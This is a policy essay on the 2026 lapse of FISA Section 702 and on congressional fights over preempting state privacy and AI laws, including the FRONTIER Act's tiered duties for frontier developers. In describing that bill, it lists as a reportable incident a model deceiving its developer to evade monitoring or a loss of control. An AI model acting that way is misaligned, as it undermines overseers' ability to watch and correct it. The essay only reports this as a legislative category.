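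Defenders add that Congress has already dealt with the abuses. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Justice Department reviewers found problems with only 127 of 9,089 searches between April 2024 and April 2025, or 1.4%. About half of the 127 involved procedural mistakes, and in 18 the agent lacked enough reason to expect foreign intelligence.

These figures are the strongest part of the defense, but they may leave out some searches. The civil society groups accused the FBI of using a software filter to search for Americans while treating those searches as exempt from the rules. If so, the published totals could be too low and the compliance rate too high. In a June letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025.

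The successes mostly show the value of collecting foreigners' communications, which the reform bills would still allow. Only one of the examples from the Republican leader's office explicitly involved searches for Americans, who were hostages abroad. The proposed exceptions for emergencies and consent might cover many such cases.

### The 2018 and 2024 renewals

In January 2018, during Trump's first term, Justin Amash and Zoe Lofgren proposed a broad reform of Section 702, including a warrant requirement. It failed in the House 183–233. Democrats supported it 125–55, although their leader, Nancy Pelosi, did not, and Republicans opposed it 178–58. Congress then renewed Section 702 for six years, by 256–164 in the House and 65–34 in the Senate. The new law required the FBI to get a court order in some criminal investigations unrelated to national security, but this requirement covered only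 a small share of its searches.

Reformers did better under President Biden. The House Judiciary Committee approved a bill with a warrant requirement 35–2, but by March 2024 House leaders had not brought it to the floor, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Leaders had also set aside the committee's unanimous bill in 2001. In April, Biggs offered the warrant requirement as an amendment to the leaders' renewal bill, and it failed on a 212–212 tie. This time Republicans supported it 128–86 and Democrats opposed it 126–84.

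The parties had thus switched sides between the two votes, much as their voters had between the Bush and Obama presidencies. The change of president was probably only one cause. The 2018 amendment was broader, and many Republicans had since become angry at the FBI over its investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. But Biden's White House lobbied against the 2024 amendment, which gave Democrats a direct reason to vote no.

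The House then passed the renewal 273–147, after three failed attempts by the count of Verge reporter Del Valle. The Senate rejected a narrower warrant amendment 42–50 and approved the bill 60–34. The law required FBI supervisors or lawyers to approve searches for Americans in advance. It also widened the range of businesses the government could order to help with surveillance. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, admitted the wording was too broad and promised to fix it. Congress had not fixed it by June 2026, so reformers had reason to distrust promises of later changes.

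The reformers' most useful gain in 2024 was a shorter renewal of Section 702. Republican holdouts got House leaders to cut it from five years to two, which meant the next fight would come in April 2026.

### Republican defections in April 2026

In 2024, while he was out of office, Trump told Republicans to "KILL FISA." As president, he asked Congress to renew Section 702 for 18 months without changes. Most Republicans supported this, but their majority was so small that a few of them voting no could stop the bill if Democrats stayed united against it.

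House leaders put off votes on April 15 and 16 while they negotiated with the holdouts. After midnight on April 17 they offered a five-year renewal instead, with new criminal penalties for misuse. Its warrant clause said only that the government "may seek a warrant", which Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, called meaningless. The offer failed 200–220 (Roll Call, *Late-night votes scuttle House push on surveillance authority*, 2026). The House then voted 197–228 against the rule for debating Trump's 18-month version.

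Twelve Republicans opposed the five-year offer and 20 opposed the rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority*. If they had voted yes, the offer would have passed 212–208 and the rule 217–208. The votes are weaker evidence of Democrats' views, since the minority party normally votes against the majority's rules whatever the bill. The House then agreed without a recorded vote to extend Section 702 to April 30.

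On April 29 the leaders tried a three-year renewal. It required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans, and agents to send a written justification for each search to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Raskin objected, NOTUS reported, that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, would be "the check and balance against Kash Patel". To win over conservatives, the leaders attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, an electronic dollar that the Federal Reserve could issue. Many conservatives fear that the government could use it to monitor what people buy.

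The House passed the package 235–191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against, according to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). If those Democrats had voted no, the bill would have failed 193–233. The reform coalition lost its power to block the bill because leaders gave some of its conservative members something else they wanted, and Democrats close to the intelligence agencies made up for the Republicans who still voted no.

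The Senate would not accept the bill because of the digital-currency ban that had helped it in the House. On April 30 the Senate sent back a plain 45-day extension instead, which the House approved 261–111 (Michigan Public, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

### The Pulte appointment and the June votes

By the start of June, Warner and Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who now chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, were close to a deal on a three-year renewal. On June 2, ten days before the deadline, Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had no intelligence experience, and had referred several of Trump's opponents to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Warner said Pulte had used confidential information as a weapon at the housing agency and asked whether anyone wanted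 to give him "the keys to the 18 intelligence agencies".

Early on June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the renewal, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat to vote yes, and seven Republicans voted no, including Lee, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* describes the lack of a warrant requirement as a key Republican objection, while Warner, who had negotiated the bill, blamed Pulte's appointment for his no vote. If all seven Republicans had voted yes, the motion would have had 54 votes, enough to begin debate but six short of the 60 the bill itself would need.

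Five days later, senators tried and failed to pass competing bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, objected to reform legislation that Wyden put forward. Wyden then objected to Cornyn's bill, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Wednesday, June 10, 2026* (2026).

On June 11 House Speaker Mike Johnson asked the House to extend Section 702 for three weeks, to July 2. He used suspension of the rules, which avoided a rule vote like the one the Republican holdouts had defeated in April but required two-thirds of those voting. The extension failed 198–218, short of the 278 votes it needed. Republicans voted 190–19 in favor and Democrats 199–7 against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 11, 2026* (2026). The remaining yes vote came from a member of neither party.

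Hours later, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor in New York, as permanent director. The announcement came too late to save the extension, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of the following day.

### Who caused the lapse

The extension needed more Democratic votes to pass on June 11. Even if all 19 House Republicans who voted no had switched, it would have had 217 votes, a simple majority but 61 short of the required two-thirds.

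Democratic yes votes fell from 42 on April's three-year renewal, which included new safeguards and a digital-currency ban, to seven on June's three-week extension. The 45-day extension of April 30 is a better comparison for the June vote because it was also short and made no reforms. More than 90 Democrats voted for it, according to The Intercept's *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine* (2026). If as many had voted for the June extension, it would have received at least 282 votes and passed.

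Pulte's appointment is the most likely reason for the drop. House Democratic leaders had let their members vote as they liked in April, but in June they issued a strong statement against the extension, citing Pulte. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had supported the three-year bill. NOTUS's *House Fails to Pass Short-Term FISA Extension as Pulte Fight Drags On* reported that he and Warner said they could accept a short extension if Aaron Lukas, the deputy director of national intelligence, became acting director instead of Pulte. They were not asking for a warrant requirement.

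Activists had also spent the six weeks since April campaigning against the Democrats who had backed renewal, and some members faced serious primary challengers. That pressure may have changed some votes, but it would not explain why Himes and Warner made replacing Pulte their condition.

Reformers dispute that Pulte alone caused the lapse. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) points out that Congress had failed to agree on a long renewal before anyone had heard of his appointment, because so many members of both parties wanted reform. This is a fair point, since if 12 Republicans had accepted the five-year offer in April, the House would have backed a renewal that ran well past June, and the Senate might have accepted it. The reform coalition was largely responsible for the short deadline, and a mostly partisan dispute over Pulte then turned the missed deadline into a lapse.

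### Surveillance after the lapse

The surveillance continued after the lapse because the FISA court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, and the law allows existing court orders to run until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government's instructions to companies and the companies' protection from lawsuits also stay in force. The FISA court can still punish a company that refuses to comply. In 2008, the court reached a similar conclusion about an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

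The Brennan Center for Justice, a group that favors reform, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could not easily get orders for nearly 350,000 people. Many foreigners with useful information don't work for any foreign power or terrorist group, so the agencies would lose some targets altogether.

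The June 2026 lapse brought so little pressure for a deal because the agencies kept most of what they needed for another nine months. Defenders of Section 702 warned of danger, but members who wanted to hold out could reply that no surveillance had stopped. In 2015, by contrast, the agencies lost their Section 215 powers as soon as the provision expired, and the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act two days later.

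The White House then made a deal harder to reach, even though Trump's intelligence chiefs called the surveillance program indispensable. Trump postponed Clayton's confirmation hearing, and Pulte took over as acting director on June 19. Trump also said he would not sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to the SAVE Act, which would require proof of citizenship and photo identification from voters, according to Fox News' *SEE IT* (2026).

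### The lame-duck push

Pulte held the job only briefly, and the Democratic unity of June did not last much longer. After the midterms, Himes and Warner again urged Congress to renew Section 702, this time before Democrats took control in January 2027. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told The Hill that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay endangered Americans at home and troops abroad.

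Himes had an interest in making reform sound imminent, since he wanted Congress to hurry. But his opponents made the same forecast. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

Opponents of the plan came from both left and right. Twenty-seven groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Due Process Institute, asked congressional leaders on November 12 to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Due Process Institute vice president Jason Pye complained of backroom deals and growing presidential power. Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reported on December 7 that dozens of House members from both parties had made the same demand and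 asked for a separate vote so they could consider privacy reforms. By then Congress had still not restored the authority.

A similar appeal failed in 2023. That November, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and 54 colleagues from both parties opposed renewing Section 702 through the defense bill (Office of Rep. Davidson, *Rep. Davidson Demands No FISA Reauthorization via NDAA*, 2023), but Congress attached a four-month extension to the bill anyway. In April 2026, renewal came up separately from the defense budget, which gave reformers an advantage they lose when renewal is part of a must-pass bill.

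### A small core and a changing majority

The table shows how many House members departed from the position a party usually takes when it holds, or doesn't hold, the White House. The percentages are shares of that party's members who voted.

| Vote on renewal | President | Democrats for | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018, six years | Trump | 65 (35%) | 45 (19%) |
| April 2024, two years | Biden | 147 (71%) | 88 (41%) |
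| April 2026, three years | Trump | 42 (20%) | 22 (10%) |
| June 2026, three weeks | Trump | 7 (3%) | 19 (9%) |

Democrats were far more willing to renew the program under Biden than under Trump, and Republicans were far less willing. The bills differed in length and content, which accounts for some of the shift, but those differences make it hard to explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. We would expect this pattern from partisan sorting, which this time affected members of Congress as well as voters.

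A smaller group also holds its position regardless of who is president. Lee, Wyden, Davidson, Lofgren and Biggs fought both the Biden and the Trump White House over warrants. About 20 House Republicans and seven Republican senators opposed renewal in 2026 against the wishes of their own party's president. We can't yet tell how many Democrats are equally committed, because they risked little by opposing Trump. Their votes under the next Democratic president will be a better test.

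The 2026 fight was mainly partisan, and it helped a durable coalition. The coalition has too few permanent members to block a renewal alone. In April they succeeded because almost all Democrats voted with them, and they failed as soon as 42 Democrats did not. In June, Democrats who were angry about Pulte gave them far more help than they needed. Many of these Democrats had never demanded a warrant, and some were ready to renew the program five months later.

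Whether the coalition can enact its reform is harder to judge, because leaders did not allow a floor vote on a real warrant requirement in 2026. The 2024 tie shows a House majority is within reach, though 128 of the votes for a warrant requirement came from Republicans when Biden was president. Reformers have three bills with much the same core, so they are better prepared than an alliance that agrees only on what it opposes. The deadline also favors them more than before. If Congress passes nothing in the lame-duck session, agencies will lose most of the program in March 2027, and Trump will have a strong reason to sign a renewal even if it includes a warrant requirement.

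The Pulte affair is also a warning for supporters of federal AI testing. Warner abandoned a renewal he had negotiated and called a strong bill within days because he did not trust the person who would oversee its use. An AI safety law would give sensitive powers to presidential appointees, so legislators who agreed on the full text could still withdraw their votes over a single appointment.

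## Federal preemption of state law in privacy and AI legislation

The Pulte dispute was about who would use a federal power. Preemption raises a similar question about who may write the rules, and disagreement over it can stop a bill even when nearly everyone agrees on what the rules should do. Consumer privacy is the clearest precedent. California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018, and leaders of both parties have since called for a national one, but Congress has not enacted one.

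### Two privacy bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to becoming a comprehensive federal privacy law. It would have limited companies to collecting the personal data they needed for permitted purposes, and let people see, correct and delete what companies held about them. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, led the bill, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 that July. The two no votes came from California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán.

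The bill would have replaced most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans. The committee rejected an amendment by Eshoo to let states pass stronger protections. Governor Newsom and California's privacy agency opposed the bill. California supplied nearly a fifth of House Democrats, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco. She said in September that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and she never brought it to the floor.

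In the Senate, the obstacle was Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. People could sue companies under the bill only after a two-year delay, and companies could still push many claims into private arbitration.

Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers co-wrote a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. It still would have displaced most state privacy laws, but it let people sue sooner and made it harder for companies to force serious claims into arbitration. Those changes satisfied Cantwell but alienated Republicans, including Ted Cruz, who objected to giving trial lawyers so much power. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that in June the drafters deleted a section that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required companies to follow basic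 AI governance practices. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, and Republican leaders still opposed the bill. On June 27, McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee's vote minutes before the meeting was due to start.

The effort has since lost its bipartisan support. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, reported that a House Republican privacy bill was stuck in committee in July 2026 and that neither party in the Senate was treating privacy as an immediate priority.

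Legislators can't easily compromise on preemption. Suppose privacy protection is scored from 0 to 10, California's law rates 7, another state has no law, and Congress is considering a national law that rates 5. If the national law replaces state laws, people in the second state gain five points and Californians lose two. If it only sets a minimum, nobody loses protection, but companies must follow two sets of rules, which many of them wanted a national law to prevent. Raising the national standard to 7 would protect Californians today, but their legislature could not move to 8 later. If Congress does nothing, Californians keep their current protection, so their representatives can accept the bill's failure.

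In *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the free-market think tank R Street Institute blamed the failure of privacy legislation partly on disputes over preemption and liability, and predicted that both issues would also make a bipartisan AI law difficult.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, 215–214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters worried that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies competing with China. According to R Street, legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of that year, most of them in the states.

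Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to fit the Senate's limits on what a budget bill can contain. Under his version, states would have to pause their AI laws to receive federal broadband funding.

Much of the opposition came from Republicans outside Washington. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected in May. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Congress to drop the moratorium, which they saw as an attack on states' right to protect their residents. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Populists such as Steve Bannon considered the measure a gift to large technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the House bill, but said afterward that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would otherwise have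 voted no.

Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a 2024 Tennessee law restricting AI copies of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted such laws and child safety laws. Critics noticed that a state law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

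That margin greatly overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted for removal because, once Blackburn had backed out, he had little chance of winning and no reason to make his colleagues defend an unpopular provision. A handful of Republicans probably decided the outcome before the roll call. Blackburn backed out because states would give up their laws and get nothing in return. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed national protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

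Blackburn acted on that view a year later, in July 2026, when she met Trump to promote a package that combined the Kids Online Safety Act with federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Duball. The Senate had passed the children's bill 91–3 in 2024, but it died in the House. House Republicans had their own version in 2026, which omitted a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children. Blackburn had sunk the moratorium but was now offering preemption as part of a trade, and the two chambers could not agree on what the states should get in return.

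### The defense bill and the executive order

Trump and House Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. Other Republicans objected, and by early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said supporters were "looking at other places" for the measure (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

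On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and there is no general federal AI statute.

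The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House released in March 2026. It would have overridden most state AI regulation while addressing children's safety, creators' rights, censorship and communities' say over data centers. Democrats objected that it left out labor, privacy, consumer redress and a serious role for the states. *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Ted Lieu's office, described the California Democrat as wanting to wait until his party had more leverage after the midterms.

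### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI, were trying to make the trade that the moratorium had lacked. Under their June 2026 draft, companies would accept federal safety duties and, for three years, states would lose the power to regulate model development. States could still regulate how people and businesses used AI. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office listed some of the state laws that the draft would preempt, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks.

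Few people liked the draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Lieu said it failed to address the concerns of civil rights, labor and watchdog groups. Many Republicans and companies objected instead that states could still regulate most uses of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance*. The legal research group LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

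On July 21, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version much closer to that, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties increase with a developer's size. The table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office; companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Companies covered | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
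| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess safety continuously |

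*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies and notes that the lowest tier has no revenue requirement. Under the June draft, a well-funded company with no sales could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations.

A critical safety incident could be the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million per day. State attorneys general who opted in could receive the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, so states would keep a role in enforcement even where they could no longer legislate.

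The outside organizations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, based on the likelihood and size of each. Under this test, a company could justify a more dangerous model by predicting greater benefits. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce.

The secretary could then halt or restrict the model. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows a provisional order of up to 45 days and a 90-day final order that the secretary could renew after making a new finding. Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. These powers are far greater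 than any in the state laws passed so far, which helps explain why some safety advocates would accept preemption in return.

### What the July bill would displace

The preemption clause would override state requirements on what AI developers disclose, how outsiders audit them and which incidents they report, but only where those requirements concern catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the intended targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over what AI their agencies buy. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive too, since it does not concern catastrophic risk.

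The clause is narrower than June's in subject but has no end date. Its wording also leaves several problems:

- It bars "new substantive obligations" without making clear whether "new" means adopted after the federal law or going beyond it. Trahan's summary implies the second reading, but a court might prefer the first.
- It has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. If the clause took effect at once, California could lose its requirement months before a federal one replaced it.
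- On incident reporting, it refers to any "AI model", whereas the federal duty applies only to frontier models. A state might be unable to require reports about a smaller model that federal law ignored. Federal officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not close this gap if smaller models became more dangerous.

The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the bill after the sponsors addressed its main concern about state authority, according to Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption of state safeguards and pointed out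 that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

According to LegiScan, three Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*, which is pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Unlike most left-right alliances on AI, the sponsors agreed on a text, but they were far from a majority.

### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep or adopt stricter ones. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she said the full text would follow.

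That change answers Haworth's objection and should appeal to the Democrats who wanted to wait for a better deal. But it takes away what Obernolte had gained in return for accepting federal duties. Trahan will need fewer House Republicans in January than she did in July, but she will still need Republican senators and probably Trump's signature. If Republicans drop out over the change, the alliance will have broken up over preemption after settling most of the harder technical questions.

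### Four ways to divide authority

Suppose a state requires both AI developers and hospitals that use AI to report serious safety incidents to its attorney general within 24 hours. Congress then passes a law that gives developers 15 days to report the same incidents to a federal agency but sets no deadline for hospitals. What happens to the state rule depends on the kind of preemption Congress chooses.

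| Option | Effect on the state's 24-hour rule | Groups it tends to win | Groups it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | The state can't enforce it against anyone; developers report federally within 15 days and hospitals don't report | AI companies, the Trump White House, Republicans most worried about China | Most Democrats, many governors, child-safety groups, populist conservatives |
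| Federal minimum | Developers and hospitals still report to the state within 24 hours; developers also report federally | Most Democrats, state legislators, consumer and safety groups | AI companies and Republicans who want one standard |
| Displacement of model rules only | Hospitals still report within 24 hours, but developers have only the federal duty | Some safety and consumer groups, moderates in both parties | Companies that want relief from rules on AI use; groups that want states to regulate models |
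| Temporary displacement | The state can't enforce the rule for, say, three years, and then can again unless Congress extends the ban | Legislators who want to test a federal system first | Companies that want permanent certainty; states unwilling to wait |

Congress can combine these options. The June draft's preemption was temporary and covered only model development, while the July bill's was narrower but permanent. The 2025 moratorium was a severe form of the first option because it included no federal reporting duty to replace the state's.

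When temporary preemption is about to expire, defenders of state law only need to block its renewal, as surveillance reformers did with Section 215. Critics of temporary preemption tend to overlook this advantage for the states. If the new federal agency has done little by then, defenders can cite its record to argue against an extension. But the states may also have lost momentum, since few legislators will spend three years writing rules they can't enforce.

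The federal minimum would be the easiest option for most Democrats to accept but the hardest to get through the Senate. Preempting only state rules on AI models looks more promising as a compromise, because governors and child-safety groups could keep the laws they fought hardest for in 2025, which mostly concern how people use AI. Advocates of frontier safety would still have to give up the state laws that matter most to them, so whether they accept it will depend on how strong the federal duties are.

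### A national rule or state authority

The best argument for a national rule is that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If one large state demands a change to the model, people in the other 49 states will probably get the changed version, though they had no vote in that state's elections. R Street therefore argues that states should not regulate frontier models beyond their borders. The federal government also knows more about weapons and foreign hackers than any state does, and few states could hire enough specialists to examine a frontier model. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July bill, favored uniform standards over "a fifty-state patchwork" even though his state would lose part of its law (quoted in Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

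Defenders of state authority can point out that states have acted while Congress has not. State legislatures have tried different approaches, and CSIS suggests that Congress could use the results as a blueprint. A national ceiling would stop most of those experiments just as models are changing fastest. It would also leave the public dependent on federal officials who might not enforce the law. The July bill would have an official appointed by the secretary of commerce run most of its system, and that appointment could be as divisive as Pulte's. State attorneys general could sue under the bill, but only to enforce rules this official wrote.

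State laws also give companies a reason to negotiate. A company that faces stricter rules in California and New York may accept a federal law to escape them, while one that has already won preemption has much less to gain. Under the moratorium, supporters of regulation would have lost that leverage and received nothing in return.

The case for uniformity is strongest when a company can't obey two laws at once, or when one state's law changes a product for the whole country. Incident reporting rules rarely cause either problem, because a developer can send nearly the same report to Washington and Sacramento, and the main state laws already share most of their duties. A requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, like the one in California's vetoed S.B. 1047, would affect users everywhere. The July bill would displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports,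 but a shutdown requirement does not clearly fall into any of those categories. Read literally, the bill would override the state rules that are easiest to comply with and might still allow the ones that most need a national decision.

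## Which framings kept both sides together

Opponents of the 2025 AI moratorium only had to defeat it, so each group could make its own argument. Supporters of a new law have less freedom, because the way they describe a problem suggests a remedy. People who think the trouble with AI is secrecy will want companies to disclose more, which may seem far too weak to people who think the trouble is corporate power. A framing therefore affects both who joins a coalition and which laws its members can agree on.

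### Liberty and checks and balances

In 2005, Patriots to Restore Checks and Balances needed language that both gun owners and the ACLU could use. It promised to protect the "fundamental freedoms guaranteed by the Fourth Amendment", which bars unreasonable searches, according to Reason's *Fourth Amendment Republicans*. Its chairman, Bob Barr, said that "liberty is not divisible, even in the face of terrorism". Through its name, the coalition made a milder argument, that a Republican could trust President Bush and still think judges and Congress should check his agents' work. The ACLU also cited the bipartisan 9/11 Commission, which wanted the executive to prove that a power made the country materially safer and was adequately supervised.

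The members shared a vocabulary but were not friends. Weyrich (2005), the chairman of the conservative Free Congress Foundation, wrote, "I detest much of what the ACLU stands for." He had joined because conservatives knew no other way to get the attention of Congress and the press. He counted seven television cameras and more than 40 reporters at one event, so the oddness of the alliance helped it get press attention.

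Reformers still appealed to the Constitution in 2026, but some wrote separately and used the language of their own supporters. Gardner (2026), writing to Congress for the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, called the proposed reforms a return to "the Founders' vision of Constitutional liberty". In an August letter, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) spoke for "civil rights and marginalized communities". Both groups asked for a warrant requirement.

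The constitutional framing suits surveillance reform because the Fourth Amendment already mentions warrants, so people who accept the principle already have a remedy, which is to require one. EPIC noted that in 2024 a bipartisan House majority passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. The framing loses members who put security first, especially after an attack.

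It also extends to AI. AI, civil rights and labor groups warned in 2026 that the Pentagon wanted its AI contractors to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, according to Demand Progress. In a separate letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and other signatories argued that AI would make privacy violations "harder to detect, easier to scale". But this argument is for limits on how government uses AI, so it does little to support rules on private companies.

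### The fear of being the target

In a 2003 remark collected by the ACLU, Weyrich said he was worried about an attorney general "named by President Hillary Rodham Clinton", not about John Ashcroft, who held the post under Bush. He feared that Clinton's appointee might treat peaceful opponents of the government as terrorists. Baptist News Global's *Rare conservative-liberal alliance urges reconsideration of Patriot Act* (2005) reports that members of the coalition warned that investigators could one day target pro-life demonstrators and defenders of traditional marriage. Weyrich and the coalition members were asking Republicans, who still held power, to imagine losing it.

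Many Republicans stopped imagining it in 2026. Jim Jordan had led the House fight for a warrant requirement, but under Trump he backed a renewal without one. "All the abuses happened when Democrats were in the White House," he said, as quoted in *House Conservatives Demand FISA Spy Power Reforms* (Caldwell, 2026). Darrell Issa of California, who had voted no in 2024 because the bill lacked a warrant requirement, also changed sides.

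Democrats moved the other way, toward opposing renewal. Dan Goldman of New York had supported it in 2024 because he trusted the program's safeguards, but now doubted that the administration would follow them. Jim Himes said that Trump had never abused the program and that he himself would know of any abuse, but he still expected many Democrats to switch because "people don't trust Donald Trump", according to QOSHE's *Trump support for warrantless spy powers leading to FISA flips* (2026), a copy of an article from The Hill.

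Jordan and Issa also cited the reforms in the 2024 law. This reason had some basis, because the number of searches had fallen sharply. But the same reforms should have reassured Democrats, and many of the Republicans who now praised the reforms had voted against them. The change of president explains why both parties shifted.

Trump openly asked Republicans to put the fear aside. He said officials had used FISA against him and might do so again, but that he was "willing to risk the giving up of my Rights and Privileges" for the country, according to Common Dreams. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican who supported renewal, challenged colleagues to explain why they would vote against the president.

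Reform groups appealed to Democrats' fear of the Trump administration. In March, 90 organizations sent Democratic leaders a letter urging them to stand firm against the White House, and Free Press (2026) promoted it as resistance to the plans of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. In June, more than 90 groups told the 42 Democrats who had supported renewal that they were "co-signing the Trump administration's mass surveillance agenda", according to EPIC (2026). This may have persuaded some Democrats, but it gave Republicans no reason to join. Dick Durbin also blamed Miller in a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record, while sponsoring a reform bill with the Republican Mike Lee. Making partisan arguments to one's own party evidently does not rule out working with the other.

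The Republicans who held out tended to talk about the surveillance power itself. Chip Roy of Texas wanted protections "whether it's this administration or future administrations". In a statement after the lapse, Warren Davidson said Section 702 should not be "a blank check to spy on Americans without a warrant" (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026).

Among voters, the partisan version of the fear seems to be more common. YouGov (2025) found that majorities of Republicans accepted government monitoring of politicians' and journalists' online activity, while fewer Democrats did. Most Americans nonetheless worried that the government could use surveillance against political opponents. Scientific American's *Political Affiliation Influences Our Fear of Data Collection* argues that people distrust the other party having their data more than they distrust government having it. Fear of being targeted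 can therefore recruit many people quickly, but a coalition needs members who have another reason to stay.

### What divided state legislators on AI

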